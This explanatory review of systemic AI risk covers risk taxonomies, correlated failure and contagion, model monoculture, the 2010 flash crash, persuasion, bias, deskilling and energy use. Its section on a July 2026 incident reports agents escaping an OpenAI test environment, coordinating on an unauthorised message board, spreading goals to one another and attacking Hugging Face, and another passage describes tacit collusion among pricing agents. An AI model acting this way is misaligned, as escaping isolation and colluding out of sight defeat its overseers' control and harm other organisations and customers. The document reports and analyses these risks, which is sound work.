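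Critch and Russell classify their fictional story "The Production Web", which includes both unemployment and possible extinction, as diffusion of responsibility because the harm comes from a system that many companies built. In the story, companies adopt software that automates management, then engineering and eventually almost every job. Goods become cheaper, most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Meanwhile, automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without people. These firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but humanity has come to depend on them and struggles to shut them down, and in the worst case everyone dies.

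In another story, people become unemployed because a chatbot advises stressed young people to get some distance from their problems, and whole groups of friends quit their jobs. Critch and Russell call this harm "bigger than expected" because the developers did not expect so many people to use the chatbot. Both stories are illustrations and give no evidence that such events are likely. They show that Critch and Russell classify harms by how they come about, and that the same harm can come about in several ways.

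*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by cause and by severity. The three causes are misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) and systemic effects. The paper also describes "risk amplifiers", such as competitive pressure, that can make any of these risks worse. Severity ranges from individual harm through catastrophe, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential risk. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk by cause and could be a catastrophe by severity. Extinction is at the top of the severity scale and could result from any of the three causes.

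| Classification | Sorted by | Unemployment | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Cause | Structure | No category; could follow from any of the causes |
| Uuk and colleagues | Subject | Economy | No category; closest to control, warfare or irreversible change |
| Slattery and colleagues | Domain | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | No category; closest to weapons, dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals |
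| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Depends on the route | Depends on the route |
| Grey and Segerie | Cause and severity | Systemic | Highest severity |

The lists agree more on which risks deserve attention than on how to classify them. Slattery and colleagues found that two kinds of risk each appeared in more than three-quarters of the documents they reviewed: socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures and limitations of AI systems. The lists consistently treat unemployment as an economic or social effect. Extinction is harder to place because the word describes how bad the outcome is, but not how it came about. A list that set "unemployment" beside "extinction" would mix a type of harm with a level of severity.

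### Overlapping categories

A single event can fall under several of Uuk and colleagues' categories because the categories describe different kinds of things. Discrimination is an outcome, a failure of governance is usually a cause, and warfare concerns the use of weapons. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It used a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case would fit under discrimination, fundamental rights and governance, and arguably under democracy.

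Risks and their sources also overlap. "Rapid development outpacing regulation" is one of the 50 sources, while the governance risk category describes AI as evolving too quickly for effective oversight.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same 24 subdomains, gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, since a company that considers biological weapons twice loses only some time. It matters much more when someone adds up the entries, because the same risk can be counted twice.

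### Counts and likelihood

The number of categories or papers covering a risk does not show how likely it is. If an editor replaces "cyberattacks" with separate entries for attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids, the list gains two entries, but no attack becomes more likely. The 50 sources of risk listed by Uuk and colleagues similarly include separate entries for the ability to persuade and the widespread use of persuasion tools. The number of papers is an equally poor measure because researchers write about what interests them or attracts funding, and ten papers may repeat one argument. Estimating a risk's likelihood requires records of past events, a tested model of how the harm comes about or, failing those, the judgement of informed people.

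Saeri and colleagues tried the last of these in a survey of 272 experts. In three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025, participants rated the risks in their field, saw other people's reasons and could revise their ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. On average, they gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average stayed above 10% for five risks, including "inequality and unemployment" at 11%. The experts did not rate extinction separately.

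The overall chance of a catastrophe depends on how correlated the risks are, as well as on these percentages. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) with independent risks, but 10% with catastrophes that always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability, but they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

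Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would qualify as a catastrophe. If 1.5 million Americans, less than 1% of the country's workforce, each lost $70,000 in pay, the total would be $105 billion. Catastrophe is the top level, so it also includes the death of every human being. The 11% for inequality and unemployment therefore does not measure how that risk compares with extinction.

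The panel may have been unusually worried, too. Some participants nominated themselves, and all participants rated only risks in which they claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records. They report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Some of that gap must come from the stricter definitions and some may come from differences between the participants, but the figures alone do not show how much.

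## Correlated failure and contagion

A fault in one AI system can harm many organisations in two ways. In **correlated failure**, many systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. In **contagion**, a failure in one system causes failures in others connected to it. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI model to read blood tests, and the model misreads a new type of sample. Both hospitals make the same mistake, even if they have no dealings with each other. Contagion would occur if one hospital's system crashed and ambulances took its patients to the other hospital, overwhelming it. Using a different model would protect the second hospital from the shared flaw but not from the extra patients.

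### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose that 1,000 firms each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail on an average day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. On most days between 4 and 16 firms fail, and the rest can cover for them. A day with 30 failures would occur less than once in a thousand years.

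Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and that anything that stops it stops all of them. Each firm still faces a 1% daily risk, and the average is still 10 failures a day. But all the firms now fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The standard deviation is now almost 100. The firms may also feel safer than they are, because they have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of getting through a month without a single failure. If the firms were independent, even one day without a failure would come only about once every 60 years on average.

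Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Let σ² be the variance of one firm's loss (the square of its standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two firms, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average loss across n firms is then:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The formula comes from counting. The variance of the total loss contains σ² once for each of the n firms, and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of firms. Dividing by n² turns the total into an average. As more firms join, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays where it is. Adding users therefore stops helping once ρ is above zero and n is large. The table gives the standard deviation of the share of firms that fail on a given day, if each has a 1% chance:

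| Correlation (ρ) | 100 firms | 1,000 firms | 1,000,000 firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The formula implies that n firms with correlation ρ spread their risk as well as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent firms, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a million firms spread their risk no better than 10 independent ones.

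Groups of firms with the same correlation between failures can have very different worst cases. Suppose each of 1,000 firms fails on about 1% of days. If about 11% of them fail on one day in eleven and none fail on the other days, the correlation is about 0.1. It is also about 0.1 if the firms mostly fail independently but a shared component takes down all 1,000 about once every three years. The worst day takes down about 110 firms in the first case and all 1,000 in the second, so a regulator who knows the correlation still needs to find out what the firms have in common.

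### How much AI users have in common

Many companies that use AI depend on the same few suppliers. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. Worldwide, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. This concentration gives a few companies political power, and it also means that a fault at one of them could disrupt many of the businesses that rely on it at the same time.

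Market shares are an imperfect guide to correlated failure. Customers of one cloud company may use data centres on different continents, and products with different names may run on the same model. It makes sense to measure directly how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice exams. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face. Good models often agree because they are both right, so the paper looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If wrong answers were random, pairs would choose the same one a third of the time on Helm and 13% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The actual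 averages were 60% and 42%.

Models agreed more if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, which suggests that buying the best model from each of several companies gives less variety than one might hope. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

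But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

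This apparent refutation depends on difficulty scores that Jo and colleagues estimated from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of the same bad training data looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess correlation between them shrank to noise. It returned as the team added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and they conclude that the Helm data can't settle whether its models are too alike.

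This dispute matters for systemic risk mainly because the remedy depends on the cause. The ρ in the formula measures how correlated failures are, whatever the reason. If models fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, their users are still harmed at the same time, and switching suppliers won't help. Switching to a model trained on different data might help if the cause is shared training data.

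Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models came from three companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes and can therefore be correlated even without a shared bias. For example, two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

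Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people, by following forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters. It is therefore weak evidence about people who copy a chatbot's answers into their work without much thought.

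### Hiring with the same software

Hiring is the best-studied example of **algorithmic monoculture**, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

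If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same list. The firm that chooses second gets the second name, and if the algorithm has wrongly ranked an excellent candidate third, both firms miss her. A separate recruiter would have given her another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly natural conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both used recruiters. A firm that switches to the algorithm improves its own pick, but it also tends to take a better candidate away from its rival, and it has no reason to count that loss, which economists call an externality.

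The harm doesn't require a crash or a bug, so it could continue for years without anybody noticing. But it may be small. In one example with three candidates, total value was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected benefit was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, there is no loss, and a shared ranking can even be better than separate rankings that are equally accurate.

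*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper) has since shown that when every firm picks the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms. The researchers find this reassuring, and it is better than having no limit, but it still allows a loss of up to half the achievable value. The result also assumes that no hire has negative value to a firm, and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. An algorithm with a strong bias against some good candidates violates the second assumption, and if the bias is bad enough, there is no limit on the loss.

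Employers that use the same hiring software could all reject the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) note in *Picking on the Same Person* that 700 companies, including more than 30 of the 100 largest in the United States, relied on a single vendor, HireVue. They tested whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people, using models that predict outcomes such as income and employment from census records. They trained some sets of models on exactly the same records and others on different samples of the same data. When the models shared records, there were generally more people whom every model in the set got wrong. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because average error rates were nearly identical.

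Sharing a large base model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, models built on CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, overlapped less in their failures than models trained from scratch on one smaller set of pictures. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the broader training kept the CLIP models from picking up the smaller set's quirks.

Commercial products' failures overlap too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three products for each of three tasks, using results from 2020 to 2022. In one test of spoken commands, the products from Microsoft, IBM and Google made errors on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If those errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, so some speakers could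 have tried all three products without finding one that worked.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job, so excluding them was not necessarily a mistake.

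In another of their simulations, each firm could hire only one person. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. The number of jobs did not change, so shared hiring software can leave some people out of work for a long time without raising the national unemployment count.

### The flash crash of 2010

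The clearest case of contagion involving automated systems predates today's AI. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market plunged and regained most of its losses within about half an hour. Staff at the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a reconstruction of the crash that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

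At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding many contracts for long, so after a few minutes their programs began to sell as well. Soon they were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and because the selling program set its pace by volume, it sold faster even though the market was in a panic.

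The fall then spread from futures to shares as traders who profit from price gaps bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, as they normally would. Many other firms had set their systems to pause after unusually large price moves, and when those systems paused together, buyers for some shares almost vanished. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly sold for one cent.

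A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in futures. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts, and when trading resumed, buyers came back and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

Each program did roughly what its owner designed it to do, and testing any one of them in a calm market would probably have revealed no problem. The cause of the crash is still not entirely settled. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

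The crash shows how contagion differs from a shared bug. If each failure causes R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If R is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until no vulnerable systems are left. A small change in how tightly systems are connected can therefore matter much more than the size of the first failure. A pause works because it lowers R while people investigate.

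### What financial authorities fear now

After 2010, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too fast. These pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 of them, and halts in some shares and funds made it harder to value others.

Financial authorities now expect AI to make trading faster and possibly more alike across funds. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Fast trading becomes dangerous when many funds learn the same lessons from the same data and then all sell at once. The IMF recommended that exchanges review their rules for pausing trading, and that regulators ask for more information from hedge funds and other large non-bank investors.

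In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed similar trading among the risks of AI in finance, along with reliance on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a trading model that makes money when markets are in turmoil might learn to cause turmoil without being told to, though it did not report that this had happened.

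Most practical measures so far deal with suppliers. Since January 2025, British regulators have been able to set and enforce standards for outside companies that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. The EU has a similar law, and in November 2025 its financial authorities named 19 critical technology providers, including the large cloud companies. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board published advice on monitoring the use of AI, because many authorities lacked the data to tell which firms depended on which models. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the Treasury and the regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and asked for stress tests specific to AI.

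These measures should help if a cloud company goes offline, since a regulator can ask a bank to show how it would cope. They do much less about models that work correctly but all sell the same bond. For that, authorities still depend mainly on trading pauses and on banks holding enough capital to absorb losses.

### Agents that interact

Trading programs can do only a few things. AI agents can also write to each other, run code and take on new tasks, so there are more ways for trouble to pass between them. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures into three types:

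- **Miscoordination:** the agents want the same thing but get in each other's way. Two delivery robots meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.
- **Conflict:** the agents want different things and end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone, as when two companies' agents buy up a scarce part to keep it from each other, and both factories stop.
- **Collusion:** the agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Pricing agents at rival petrol stations might each learn that cutting the price starts a price war, and keep prices high without exchanging a word.

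Collusion among agents differs from the other failures because the agents' owners may welcome it. It harms customers, and it can happen without an illegal agreement appearing in any log.

These types can occur in the same system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical electricity grid in which many agents buy and sell power. The agents might copy one another's trades and make prices swing, or they might settle into tacit collusion. The study identifies possible failures but does not estimate how likely they are.

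Experiments with today's language models are mostly small, but they show how little a crowd of agents can add. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes markets in which agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Ten copies of the same model had an average error correlation of about 0.68, so they tended to be right or wrong together and were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. This suggests that the other nine agents were of little use, though the gap is well within the margin of error and doesn't show that the market made the agents worse.

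Correlated failure is a risk for companies that use several agents to check each other's work. If each agent has a 10% chance of missing a mistake, three independent checkers would all miss it one time in a thousand, but three copies with the same blind spot might all miss it one time in ten.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents did real damage. They escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts one of the leaderboards described above and a large collection of AI models and data. The attack was not part of the test. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and tests, but these agents found a way to communicate and used an unauthorised shared message board.

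METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several days of coordinated hacking by AI agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board between 7 and 13 July, each from its own test environment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article *OpenAI*, they sent more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

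Both correlated failure and contagion seem to have been at work. OpenAI concluded that agents had adopted goals from one another, which is a fairly pure form of contagion because an aim spread rather than a broken file. OpenAI also traced the activity to one of several new research models. Copies of the same model are likely to respond to a suggestion in similar ways, so a message that persuades one agent has a good chance of persuading another. Testing a single agent in isolation could not have revealed how the group would behave.

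The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. Evidence of how the behaviour developed before then comes largely from OpenAI itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led the company to respond sooner.

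The incident harmed one company and did not break down any system on which a society depends, so it was not systemic by the definition used here. It is more useful as evidence about the mechanism. Before July 2026, hundreds of agents secretly working together was mainly a hypothetical scenario described by researchers. Whether people could permanently lose control of such a group is a separate question that belongs with the risk of extinction.

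### One patch for everyone

Sharing a model also has advantages. When a developer fixes a flaw, every customer can benefit at once, whereas separate systems must each be repaired, and some firms will never do it. More users also means more people who may notice a flaw and report it. A developer with many customers can afford better security than a small firm could. The shared model may also perform better. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did.

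Suppose the shared model in the opening example fails once in 1,000 days, while each separate system fails once in 100. The average number of failures then falls from 10 a day to one. A firm that cares only about its own losses would choose the shared model.

Society's choice between a shared model and separate systems depends on whether 1,000 failures on the same day do more harm than 1,000 spread over several months. If they don't, the shared model does a tenth as much harm as the separate systems. But if harm rises with the square of the number of firms that are down, because each failure makes the others harder to cope with, the shared model does about nine times as much. It would then have to fail roughly 90 times less often than the separate systems to do less harm. Nobody knows how harm actually rises with the number of simultaneous failures, and the relationship surely differs between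 music recommendations and hospital records.

Patches are less likely to fix failures that all the available products share than other failures. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems as their developers improved them. Cases that every product got wrong made up 27% of the errors that an improved product could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. When Amazon improved its software for judging whether a piece of writing was positive or negative, it corrected 303 errors on one test, and for each of them, at least one competitor had already been right. These figures come from older and simpler systems, and nobody has shown that they hold for current language models.

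A patch also goes to everyone, so a bad one can cause the failure it was supposed to prevent, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Developers can reduce that danger by sending an update to a few customers first and waiting a day, but this doesn't help with a flaw that has been in the model from the beginning. To cope with that kind of flaw, a hospital or a bank needs a way to keep working without the model, which often means having employees who still know how to do the job.

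## Harms that accumulate from small effects

**Cumulative harm** is damage to a collective good that results from many effects, each too small to count as a serious injury. For example, hospital staff who work with AI every day may gradually forget how to do their jobs without it. No single shift makes a noticeable difference, but over time the hospital may become less competent and less safe. Other collective goods that can be damaged this way include public trust, equal opportunity and a stable climate.

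### Harm without a plaintiff

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, using the example of a face recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A man whom the police wrongly stop because of the system suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the group. Everybody, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and societal harm is damage to that interest.

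Courts deal mainly with individual harm, and Smuha gives several reasons why victims may never sue. They may not know that an algorithm was involved, or be able to prove that it caused their loss. The loss may be smaller than the cost of a lawyer. They may have agreed to the practice in exchange for a free service, although their consent doesn't cover the other people affected. And when thousands of organisations each contribute a little to the harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules also focus on individual harm, along with technical risks and illegal content, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

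It helps to split the total into two parts. If n people each suffer a small harm h, then:

total harm = n × h + S(n)

S(n) is the damage to the shared good beyond the individual harms. If it grows in proportion to n, halving the use of a product halves this damage. If it has a threshold, it stays near zero for a long time and then jumps, so a decade with little damage is poor evidence that the next will be similar. Researchers can often measure the individual harm, h, and most of the disagreement about cumulative harm is about S(n).

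### Persuasion and false content

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

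The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still did better:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
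| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed seems to explain much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied, so a campaign would lose little by letting its chatbot make false claims.

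In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus after about four and a half months, they detected no remaining effect.

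These experiments did not measure votes, and changing opinions is several steps away from changing the result of an election. Suppose a million people vote, and a campaign gets 50,000 of them to spend 15 minutes with its chatbot. If 2% of those people switch sides and still feel that way on election day, which is a generous assumption, the campaign gains 1,000 votes and its opponent loses 1,000. This changes the margin by 0.2% of the votes cast. Persuasion may grow roughly in proportion to the number of conversations, but the winner changes only if the shift is larger than the existing margin, so a shift of this size would decide only a very close election. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of the effect cancels out.

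The hardest step may be reaching the 50,000 people. Bengio and colleagues point out that putting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns using their models found little evidence that people had shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. However, this evidence predates the newest models and reveals little about private conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

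AI also produces falsehoods that nobody intended. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 made things up 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Newer models generally make things up less often, but they also write more convincingly, so readers may be more likely to act on the errors that remain. Hacker and colleagues worry that such errors could eventually undermine trust in information, including evidence in court. There could be a threshold here too. A court can call an expert to examine an occasional forgery, but if forgeries become common, honest people will also struggle to prove that their documents are real. This threshold is a reasonable inference about S(n), but chatbot error rates do not show how close any court is to it.

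### Discrimination across many decisions

A small bias can compound over a career. At a hypothetical company, employees need five promotions to reach the top, and at each one a woman's chance is 95% of an equally good man's. Her chance of reaching the top is then 0.95^5, or 77%, of his. No woman could prove the bias from a single missed promotion. The gap can also reinforce itself if the company trains its next model on its records, in which most senior managers are men. An applicant is less likely to escape the bias if other employers use the same model.

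One of the best-documented cases is a widely used American program that selected patients for extra medical care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of selected patients from about 18% to 47%.

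The evidence on language models is less consistent. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three models match CVs to job descriptions, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that several leading models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Hacker and colleagues review research showing that training can reduce open bias, though hidden associations seem to grow with model size in some model families.

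These hiring studies measure how a model treats a set of CVs, not who gets hired. If different models lean in different directions, some of the bias may cancel out across employers, though this doesn't help an applicant whom one of them has rejected. Hacker and colleagues argue that exclusion from jobs, housing and credit reinforces itself, and that correcting the model later cannot undo the damage. That seems right for the health care program, where one rule affected a very large number of patients. Whether it is right for hiring depends on how many employers let a model make the decision and how similar their models are, and these experiments do not establish either.

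### Skills and judgement

Evidence from colonoscopy gives some support to NICE's worry that staff could lose their own skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find growths. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, rather than the 6% that Bengio and colleagues report.

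This was the only direct evidence of lost skill in the review, and it is not conclusive. Budzyń and colleagues compared different patients at different times, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Beginners may even benefit from such software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with it later did better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

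People can also fail to use skills they still have. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. In another study, of 666 people, those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower. This evidence is weaker because people who dislike checking things may use AI more.

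Lost skill does little harm while the software works, but when it fails, the damage depends on how many people have lost the same skill. A colleague can take over from one doctor who is out of practice, but if all the doctors are, the hospital has no substitute for the software and nobody to teach the next generation. Some researchers also fear that people with weaker judgement would be worse at overseeing AI, which could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues accept that individual losses could together cross a threshold for society, but call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say that methods for detecting them are lacking.

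### Electricity and the environment

Environmental effects are easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of this electricity use.

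*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) distinguishes this direct footprint from systemic effects, which arise when AI changes what the rest of the economy does. If software makes drilling cheaper, for instance, an oil company may extract more oil, and the direct footprint of AI will not include the resulting emissions. Greater efficiency can also lead to greater use, which is known as the rebound effect. If a developer halves the electricity needed per answer and people then ask for three times as many answers, consumption rises by half. Path dependence can make such effects last. A utility that builds a gas power station to supply a data centre, for example, has a reason to run it for decades.

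Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. This is consistent with a rebound effect, but the company might have grown just as fast without the savings. The systemic effects are even harder to measure, and AI can also cut emissions, for example by helping factories waste less energy. Schön and colleagues rely on a literature review and six interviews, which can show how damage might spread but not whether AI does more environmental harm than good.

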